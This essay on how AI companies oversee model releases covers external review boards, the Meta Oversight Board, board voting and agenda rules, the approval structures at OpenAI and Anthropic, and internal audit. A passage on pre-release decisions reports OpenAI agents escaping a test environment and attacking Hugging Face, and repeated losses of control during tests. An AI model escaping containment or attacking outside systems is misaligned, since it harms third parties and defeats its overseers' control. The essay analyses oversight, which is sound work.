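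An external board is a separate organisation that has a contract with the company. Its members have less to fear from the company, and the contract can make their decisions legally binding. But they depend on the company for much of their information and take longer to understand it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to such a board, because it would take away some of their power. Even with a binding contract, a company could still launch against the board's decision. The worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking the contract, which a rich company might accept as a cost of launching.

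A company can reduce the trade-off. Some members of an external board could attend project meetings, and engineers could come to the board's meetings to explain test results. Members could also get to know a few trusted employees, which would help them notice when management is withholding bad news, delaying it or burying it in a long document. Employees with a grievance may exaggerate problems, so the paper advises boards to check several sources against one another.

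The paper suggests that a special committee choose the first members and that the board then choose its own. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Members should never be removed for a decision that the company disliked. This would protect them from the company, but it would also create the self-appointed guardians that worry Fried and Reiter. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a central organisation to oversee the boards of several companies. Nobody has built one, and someone would still have to decide who appointed its members.

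Pay for reviewers varies widely. Axon paid members of its review board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure sums. Low pay leaves members freer to resign, but it also limits how many hours a company can expect from them, and a complicated model takes many hours to review. The paper argues that indirect funding is better, for instance through a trust that the company pays several years in advance, because a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage.

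One member's conflict of interest matters less on a larger board, because each member has a fifth of the votes on a board of five but a twentieth on a board of twenty. Larger boards can also take on more cases, but their members find it harder to agree.

The paper warns that a board can make a company less careful if other teams expect the board to catch their mistakes and so assess risks less thoroughly. The paper's recommendations are based on reasoning and a handful of cases, several of them failures. No study has compared the release decisions of companies with different kinds of boards.

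### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed external board at a technology company. Meta created it after scandals that included Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Its members, about 20 people around the world, hear disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the members. They serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice.

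Yoshino and Lemos, two members of the Oversight Board, want AI companies to copy parts of its arrangement. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they call for outside bodies with funding that a company cannot take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. They would judge the company by a standard that it could not change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. They would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both kinds.

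That covers five of the six questions well. The sixth is what members may see, and the proposal's minimum requirements include no right to the company's information. The omission is surprising, because access has been a persistent problem for the authors' own board, the Oversight Board. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board admits it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

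The authors, who disclose that they are board members, also have a stake in the idea because the board is looking for work beyond Meta. Its co-chair, Carozza, wrote at the start of the year that the board was expanding its work to help the wider technology industry, with a focus on AI and young people (*What We're Working on Next*, 2026). In October it published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Engadget reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the board when it released a study of AI models that July.

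New clients would make the Oversight Board less dependent on Meta, which cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to sources quoted in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. On 28 May the board announced that Meta had committed enough extra money to fund it through 2028 (CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*). The board's trust receives several years' funding in advance, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend, but the board still has to negotiate with the company it judges whenever the money runs low.

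The record of Meta's Oversight Board gives some support to the authors' case. Yoshino describes the hardest test of the board's authority in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast interview. The board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, seemed to threaten his opponents with violence. Board members feared he would ban Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta disagreed with the decision but removed the video. Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every such order.

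These orders cover only whether a post stays up or comes down. The board has issued more than 200 of them, and Yoshino thinks they have mattered less than its advice, because many corrected obvious mistakes. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, such as labelling manipulated media. By its own count, about 75% have been adopted in whole or in part, though a partial adoption may be a small one. Still, this suggests that publishing advice and requiring the company to answer it can change the company's behaviour even when the advice is not binding.

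Meta also keeps control of its own rules. Its Oversight Board can test them against human rights law but can only recommend changes. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The board had no input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. In April the board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", and in its first rulings since the change it ordered the company to remove several posts containing racist slurs. In a statement, Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up but did not mention those ordering removals, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported.

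Meta hoped that other platforms would join its Oversight Board. Yoshino says that the ones the board approached saw it as beholden to Meta, worried about confidentiality, and could read its published opinions for free. Other platforms told Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, that they hadn't joined because their reputations were in less trouble than Meta's. Yoshino says that if the board were starting now, several companies should fund it. He also expects AI companies to wait for a crisis before they set up anything similar.

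Frazier, the interview's other host, argued that many disputes over social media posts are easy to judge, while decisions about AI require expertise that few people have. Mistakes about AI are also harder to reverse. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it, so a review body for AI would have to act before release. It would have fewer cases, though. The Oversight Board hears a tiny fraction of the disputes on Meta's platforms, while a company that launches a few major models a year could send all of them to its reviewers.

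### Counting votes on a nine-member board

Even a board with binding powers and well-chosen independent members can be weak if its voting rules are wrong. DeepMind, for example, once negotiated for a 3-3-3 board. If its nine seats were split equally between the AI laboratory, its parent company and independent members, and a simple majority decided, the laboratory and its parent could together outvote the independent members.

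The groups have equal formal power, because any two can outvote the third. But if the laboratory and the parent both want a release, they win by six votes to three, even if all three independents think the model is dangerous. To block the release, the independents would have to win over two company members.

If the laboratory wants the release and the parent does not, each side has three votes and the three independents decide the matter. Whichever side wins two of them wins by five to four. But when both companies stand to profit from a release, their six votes can approve it without any of the independents, who therefore have no power when the public most needs them.

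Now suppose the laboratory's members must recuse themselves because the board is reviewing their own work. Six members remain. If the parent's three favour the release and the three independents oppose it, the vote is tied, and the result depends on whether a release needs the board's approval or goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it. In every row of this table, the independents vote against the release.

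| Positions of the two companies | For | Against | If the board must approve | If the board must vote to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and parent both for | 6 | 3 | Release | Release |
| Laboratory for, parent against | 3 | 6 | No release | No release |
| Laboratory against, parent for | 3 | 6 | No release | No release |
| Laboratory recused, parent for | 3 | 3 | No release | Release |

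If the board must approve a release, a three-to-three tie means the model isn't released. The three independents, who were powerless before the recusal, can then block a release by voting together. The parent needs to win over only one of them, so it matters a great deal who chose them. If the board must instead vote to stop a release, the parent's three votes are enough to force a tie and the model is released. Giving the chair a casting vote would also settle ties, but whoever appoints the chair would then control the decision.

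Recusal can also remove the more cautious members. On a body with three of a laboratory's founders, three executives from its parent company and three independent members, the founders might want another six months of tests while the executives want to release the model now. The founders and independents can delay the release by six votes to three. If the founders withdraw, the vote is tied, and the model is released if the rules favour release in a tie. The parent's executives also have an interest in the release, so it is hard to justify recusing only the founders. If both groups withdraw, any two of the three independents can decide.

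That may not be possible if the board has a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote. A common quorum is a majority of the seats, which is five here, so three independents would be too few. Even if only the laboratory's members were recused, any two of the remaining six could prevent a decision by staying away. The board could avoid this by basing the quorum only on the members who are free to vote.

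It also matters whether a majority means most of the votes cast or most of the seats. If five of the nine seats must agree and the laboratory's members recuse themselves, the parent's members would need two of the three independents to approve a release. But if a release went ahead unless the board voted to stop it, the independents would need two of the parent's members to stop it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, which here may mean either holding a model back or releasing it, depending on the default.

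A company could keep the independent members from being outvoted without relying on recusal. It could require seven of nine votes for a release, which would let any three members block it, though the laboratory or the parent could then do so for selfish reasons. Or it could require a majority that includes at least two independent members. The board would also need a fair way to decide who must withdraw, because in an ordinary vote the six company members could decide that none of them had a conflict.

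These rules matter only when the board gets to vote, and whoever sets the agenda can decide when it does and on what. The chair might call a vote before the last test results arrive, or class a new model as a minor update that needs no review. Where there are more than two options, even the order of the votes can determine the result. Suppose the groups rank three options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
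|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Release to everyone | Release to selected customers | Hold back |
| Laboratory | Release to selected customers | Hold back | Release to everyone |
| Independents | Hold back | Release to everyone | Release to selected customers |

The independents might rank the options this way because releasing the model only to selected customers would give a few firms an advantage and keep it from outside researchers. Six of the nine members prefer releasing to everyone over releasing to selected customers, six prefer releasing to selected customers over holding the model back, and six prefer holding it back over releasing to everyone. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each option loses to one of the others.

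A chair who wants a full release can first hold a vote between a limited release and holding the model back. The limited release wins, then loses to the full release. A chair who wants to hold the model back can start with the full release against the limited one. The full release wins, then loses to holding back. Nobody has to change their mind or break a rule, though members who see what the chair is doing could vote tactically to prevent it.

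A charter can limit a company's control over when its review board meets and what it votes on. It can require a vote on every model above a set capability level, once members have had the test results for a fixed number of days. It can also let any three members call a meeting or add an option to the ballot. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. The Oversight Board depends on Meta for some of its agenda, and Platformer reported in 2026 that Meta was sending it fewer cases and policy questions.

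## Who approves models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A review board can judge only the models that reach it, so it matters who sees a worrying test result first. Suppose a company plans to launch a model in a week, and tests suggest it may be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. The result is close to a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, and the testers disagree about whether the model has crossed it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision goes first to the chief executive. The companies differ in who else has to agree, who finds out, and who could reverse the decision before the launch.

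### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a case much like this in August and September 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may release it only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

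OpenAI's own staff run the tests, though accounts differ on which staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

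In the example, the advisory group might recommend a month's delay. Its members work for Sam Altman, so they have the same problem as an engineer whose research lead wants to launch. A formal recommendation is harder to ignore than an engineer's complaint, but Altman can still reject it.

In August, OpenAI gave notice that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused some of its training and testing, and said it would add safeguards and update the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. It released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

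OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for weeks, so the two days are less alarming than they sound. A better objection is that the framework did not say which safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had intended to specify them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that called OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, argues that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them. Whoever approved Astra was therefore deciding both what counted as enough protection and whether the model had it. It is not publicly known whether the directors' committee voted on the release.

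In November OpenAI described a longer series of reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outsiders. Early reviews are useful because a model can do damage before release. OpenAI also said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

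The November description is vaguer about who decides. Under it, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the directors' committee. That wording doesn't require either body to see every decision, so it matters who chooses the cases, as it did with Google's ATRC.

OpenAI also wants its teams to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. But if the team that wants to continue also writes the safety case, it is likely to choose the evidence much as the lawyers and negotiators in the bargaining experiments did.

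OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company complies with the AI laws of California and the European Union. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain says that the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, but the newer document omits this role. If that is right, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the commitments that California can most easily enforce.

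### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after dismissing and reinstating Altman. OpenAI (2024) said four directors would lead it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts also sat on it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman ran the company whose safety decisions the committee was reviewing, helped write its recommendations, and received them as a director.

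Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, none of them OpenAI executives. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety tests and to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep advanced AI under human control, joined the committee in September 2026. The committee now has five members if the four from September 2024 remain and nobody else has joined, but OpenAI's announcement of his appointment named only him and Kolter.

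Several members have relevant ties outside the committee. Kolter is a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and was a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, according to Datadog's 2025 speaker profile, *Zico Kolter*. A security company can gain when AI developers spend more on protection, but it may also want those developers as customers, so this interest could push Kolter toward either stricter or more lenient reviews. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Seligman was general counsel of Sony.

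Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He may therefore have to assess safety methods that grew out of his own work. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that, in his government job, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government's decisions from his role at OpenAI, but they do not address his history with the company when he votes on the committee.

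Christiano has criticised OpenAI, though. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He advised the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is better evidence than anything Google has published about the ATRC. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee,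 or that the committee has never asked for a delay that would have hurt the company much.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI agreed to conditions that protect the committee's powers better than a company policy would.

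When directors of OpenAI Group decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two. The restriction may be hard to enforce, because a director who wants a launch for the revenue can argue that it brings useful AI to the public sooner or keeps a less careful rival from getting ahead.

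The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter told reporters that OpenAI's agreements with two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI would now have to break them to do so.

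Other conditions concern the people and resources around the committee:

- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.
- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- Directors who serve on both boards must have annual training on their duties to each.
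- OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- The leaders of both organisations must meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

Christiano's appointment seems to meet the condition about a second director, since he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Otherwise the two boards have almost the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. If the committee still includes D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of its five members are also directors of the company it reviews. They could outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by simple majority, but how it votes is not publicly known.

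Altman sits on both boards too. He is not on the committee, but he is a director of the Foundation it belongs to. It is unknown whether he helps choose the committee's members.

The Foundation itself has a financial interest. At the time of the restructuring it owned 26% of OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion, and it can receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. The committee members would not lose that money personally, but the charity they govern would have less to spend on curing diseases and its other causes. OpenAI presents this link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's success as an advantage, which it is for funding grants.

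The critics' other main complaint is that the committee lacks the means to do its work. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may be weak evidence about the committee. But without its own staff, the committee would depend on OpenAI's managers to explain the test results.

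Critics also question how independent the directors are. Altman is the only OpenAI manager on either board. But in July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. A customer may want a new model as soon as possible, or may want it to be safe to use. OpenAI says its structure keeps the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the committee's oversight.

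### Decisions made before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The power to halt a release was of little use then, because nobody was proposing a release. Staff made the important decisions, which were about whether to keep testing.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's later disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. It is not known whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee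 is overseeing the company's investigation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's conditions in 2025, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The defendants include OpenAI Group and the Foundation that oversees it (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

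The reviews OpenAI described two days after the lawsuit cover the research stage. They would help in a case like this one only if the people running a test have to report problems to someone who can stop the test.

### Two founders decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff who tested a model wrote a report on what it could do. The report went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the report with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's agreement.

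In the example, the directors and trustees would probably learn of the result and the decision to proceed a few days before the launch. They could object, but the launch would go ahead by default unless the board stepped in, as it would after a tied vote on the nine-member board.

Requiring two people to approve a model is a good safeguard if they have different interests. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, was Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over. Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, so he helped judge research he led.

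Amodei and Kaplan have nearly identical financial interests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, that Amodei held about 245 million shares and Kaplan about 242 million at the end of September 2026. If Amodei's stake biases him towards a launch, Kaplan's stake probably biases him too.

There are reasons to trust Anthropic's founders more than most executives. They left OpenAI to build a company around their own ideas about AI safety, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end it. In the earlier worked example, the public would accept up to a 1% chance of harm, while a reviewer who gave the public a tenth as much weight as their own stake would accept up to 5.5%.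 If the reviewer gave away four-fifths of the stake and took no interest in how the charities fared, the limit would fall to 2.5%. The pledge also doesn't change a founder's pride in the model or belief that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead.

### The February 2026 revision

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose such changes, but the board had to approve them after consulting the trust.

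The argument for the change is that a company that holds back alone will fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. That could well be true, but the change makes the decision in the example harder to check. If tests showed that the model was over the threshold and its safeguards weren't ready, the old policy gave Amodei and Kaplan a rule to cite to impatient investors or colleagues. Without the rule, they have to judge whether a pause would do any good. That depends partly on estimates about rivals, and a founder has a stake in what those estimates are.

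The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in the argument, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so give every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She also thinks Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots do, a criticism of the standard that would apply whoever made the decisions.

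On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February revision. The statement is partly about who decides, because the signatories dispute the judgement of the people the old commitment would have bound. Anthropic's best answer is its defence of the revision, that a pause by one company would not stop the others. But to accept that defence, the public has to trust the founders' view of the race they are in.

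### A trust that chooses most of the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main protection against pressure for profit. Anthropic created it in 2023, and *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Christiano was among the first five, so he has served on the oversight bodies of both companies. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, now chairs the trust. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to the trust.

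The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and was later to choose two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also gets advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. According to the 2026 prospectus, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

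The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or stop a model themselves. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. But a board can replace a chief executive, and the trustees can replace directors who refuse to act. This might work against an executive who was careless for a year. It would be a drastic and slow way to stop a launch planned for next week, so in practice the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had already chosen.

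Anthropic's lawyers consider this distance from daily decisions a strength. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, told TheWrap that it could, although she supported the experiment. Anthropic's directors have duties to stockholders as well as to the public, so they are less likely to put the whole company at risk for the mission.

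A more basic doubt is whether the trust can resist the stockholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that, because the arrangement was experimental, it included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not published the terms or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Another post on the forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence.

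### What the founders keep

The prospectus weakens the complaint about investors and strengthens the one about founders. The seven co-founders will hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide how to vote it. Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Kaplan would need the support of only one other founder.

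Anthropic says it gives the founders voting control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects them from investors who want a model released early. But Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders' votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, so they could sell most of their stock and keep control.

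The founders' special share may also make it easier for them to change the trust, which is supposed to oversee them. If changing the trust took 75% of all votes and the special share counted, outside investors could never change it alone. The founders could change it with about half of the remaining votes, and together they already own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, which also carry votes.

The trust was created to make Anthropic's board more independent, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. That status exempts the company from another safeguard of board independence, the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still elects its own directors, so her influence is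 probably greatest over the other seats.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House. Neither is a founder or an Anthropic executive. It is not clear whether the committee can hold back a model or only advise the full board.

### The same tests for both companies

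This table applies the six tests of independence to the bodies that could overrule each company's chief executive on a release.

| Test | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members | Foundation's board, which includes Altman; his part in the choice is unknown | Trustees elect their successors and most directors; founders' votes can decide the other seats |
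| Financial interests | Foundation owns a large stake in the company; members' own holdings unknown | Trustees are financially disinterested; the Amodeis each own over 240 million shares |
| Access to information | Chair can attend company board meetings; whether the committee has its own staff is unknown | Board and trust see the report and decision before deployment (2024 policy) |
| Binding power | Can halt a release; exact scope unpublished | Board can overrule executives; trust can only replace directors; safety committee's power unclear |
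| Standard applied | Company's own framework, with only the mission to count on safety questions | Company's own policy, without the earlier commitment to pause |
| Publication of decisions | Two formal delays known from testimony; models and reasons unknown | Unknown whether the board or trust has ever stopped a release |

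## Separating review from product inside the company

Directors and trustees can overrule a chief executive only if someone tells them what the tests found. That person is usually an employee, paid by the company that wants to release the model. Other industries, which have had this problem for much longer, usually have the employees who check a risk report to a different boss from the employees who create it.

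### The three lines model

The most common way to divide these jobs is the three lines model, which became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis exposed how badly many banks had managed risk. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which published an update on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*.

Suppose, as before, that tests suggest a new AI model may be able to break into well-protected computer systems. A company that followed the three lines model would handle the result in this order:

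1. The people who build and sell the model own the risk. The head of research orders the tests, adds safeguards and reports the results.
2. Risk specialists monitor the people who own the risk. They help to design the tests but also challenge the results, perhaps by asking for another week of attempts to make the model attack a realistic network. They belong to management, often under a chief risk officer.
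3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups. They ask whether the tests could have found the danger, whether the specialists had time to challenge the results, and whether anyone moved the danger threshold after seeing them. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The chief risk officer tells the directors how dangerous the model seems, and the chief auditor tells them how much to trust that judgement.

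*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that internal auditors may advise management but may not make its decisions. An auditor who helped approve a model would later have to audit that approval. The IIA accepts that a chief auditor sometimes also takes on risk monitoring, but says the company then needs safeguards to protect the auditor's independence.

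The three lines of defense model is much more popular than the evidence for it justifies. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small, and managers may perceive a fall in risk even when the actual risk hasn't changed.

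Critics have also found weaknesses in the model that would matter at an AI company. The people who own a risk have often had stronger incentives to make money than to reduce the risk. The specialists who monitor them may work so closely with them that they adopt the same attitudes, or may see only what the risk owners choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. Schuett thinks these are reasons to implement the model carefully, and that it is more useful to ask how to make it work at a particular company than whether it works in general.

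### Internal audit at an AI company

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that the laboratories building the most advanced models need internal auditors. Alphabet and Microsoft already had them when he looked, but the laboratories did not seem to. Much of his case is that the people who develop a model often test it too, and because pausing its development would be extremely costly, they have an incentive to conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend their meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its safety framework or treats it as a formality. They could also compare the company's tests with those of other developers to look for dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for.

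Internal auditors would also give directors a source of information besides the chief executive. Schuett uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as an example of how much harm poor information can do, though he says it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome. Employees could also take complaints to the auditors. For example, an engineer whose research lead had threatened to fire them could bring evidence to the auditors, who could inform the board without any sensitive information leaving the company.

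Schuett expects executives and researchers to find auditors annoying and bureaucratic. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and might have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could also benefit the company. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

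Senior managers can also informally influence auditors who do not report to them. Few people understand both AI and auditing, so a company may end up with independent auditors who cannot follow the researchers' explanations.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three things that auditors could examine:

- The model itself, including whether the tests for dangerous abilities are valid. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, slows releases most and goes out of date fastest.
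- The systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft.
- The way the company makes decisions, including who approves a release and who can override a safety committee. This is the cheapest audit, and its results stay valid longest.

An audit of decision-making is the most useful of these for conflicts of interest. It could reveal that an executive had rejected a recommended delay, or that a worrying result had never reached the board. Auditors are also supposed to judge whether a company's policy is good enough, but that is harder. Schuett points out that no established audit method exists for the most advanced AI, so an auditor who thought a danger threshold was too high would have only a personal opinion with which to challenge the research team's.

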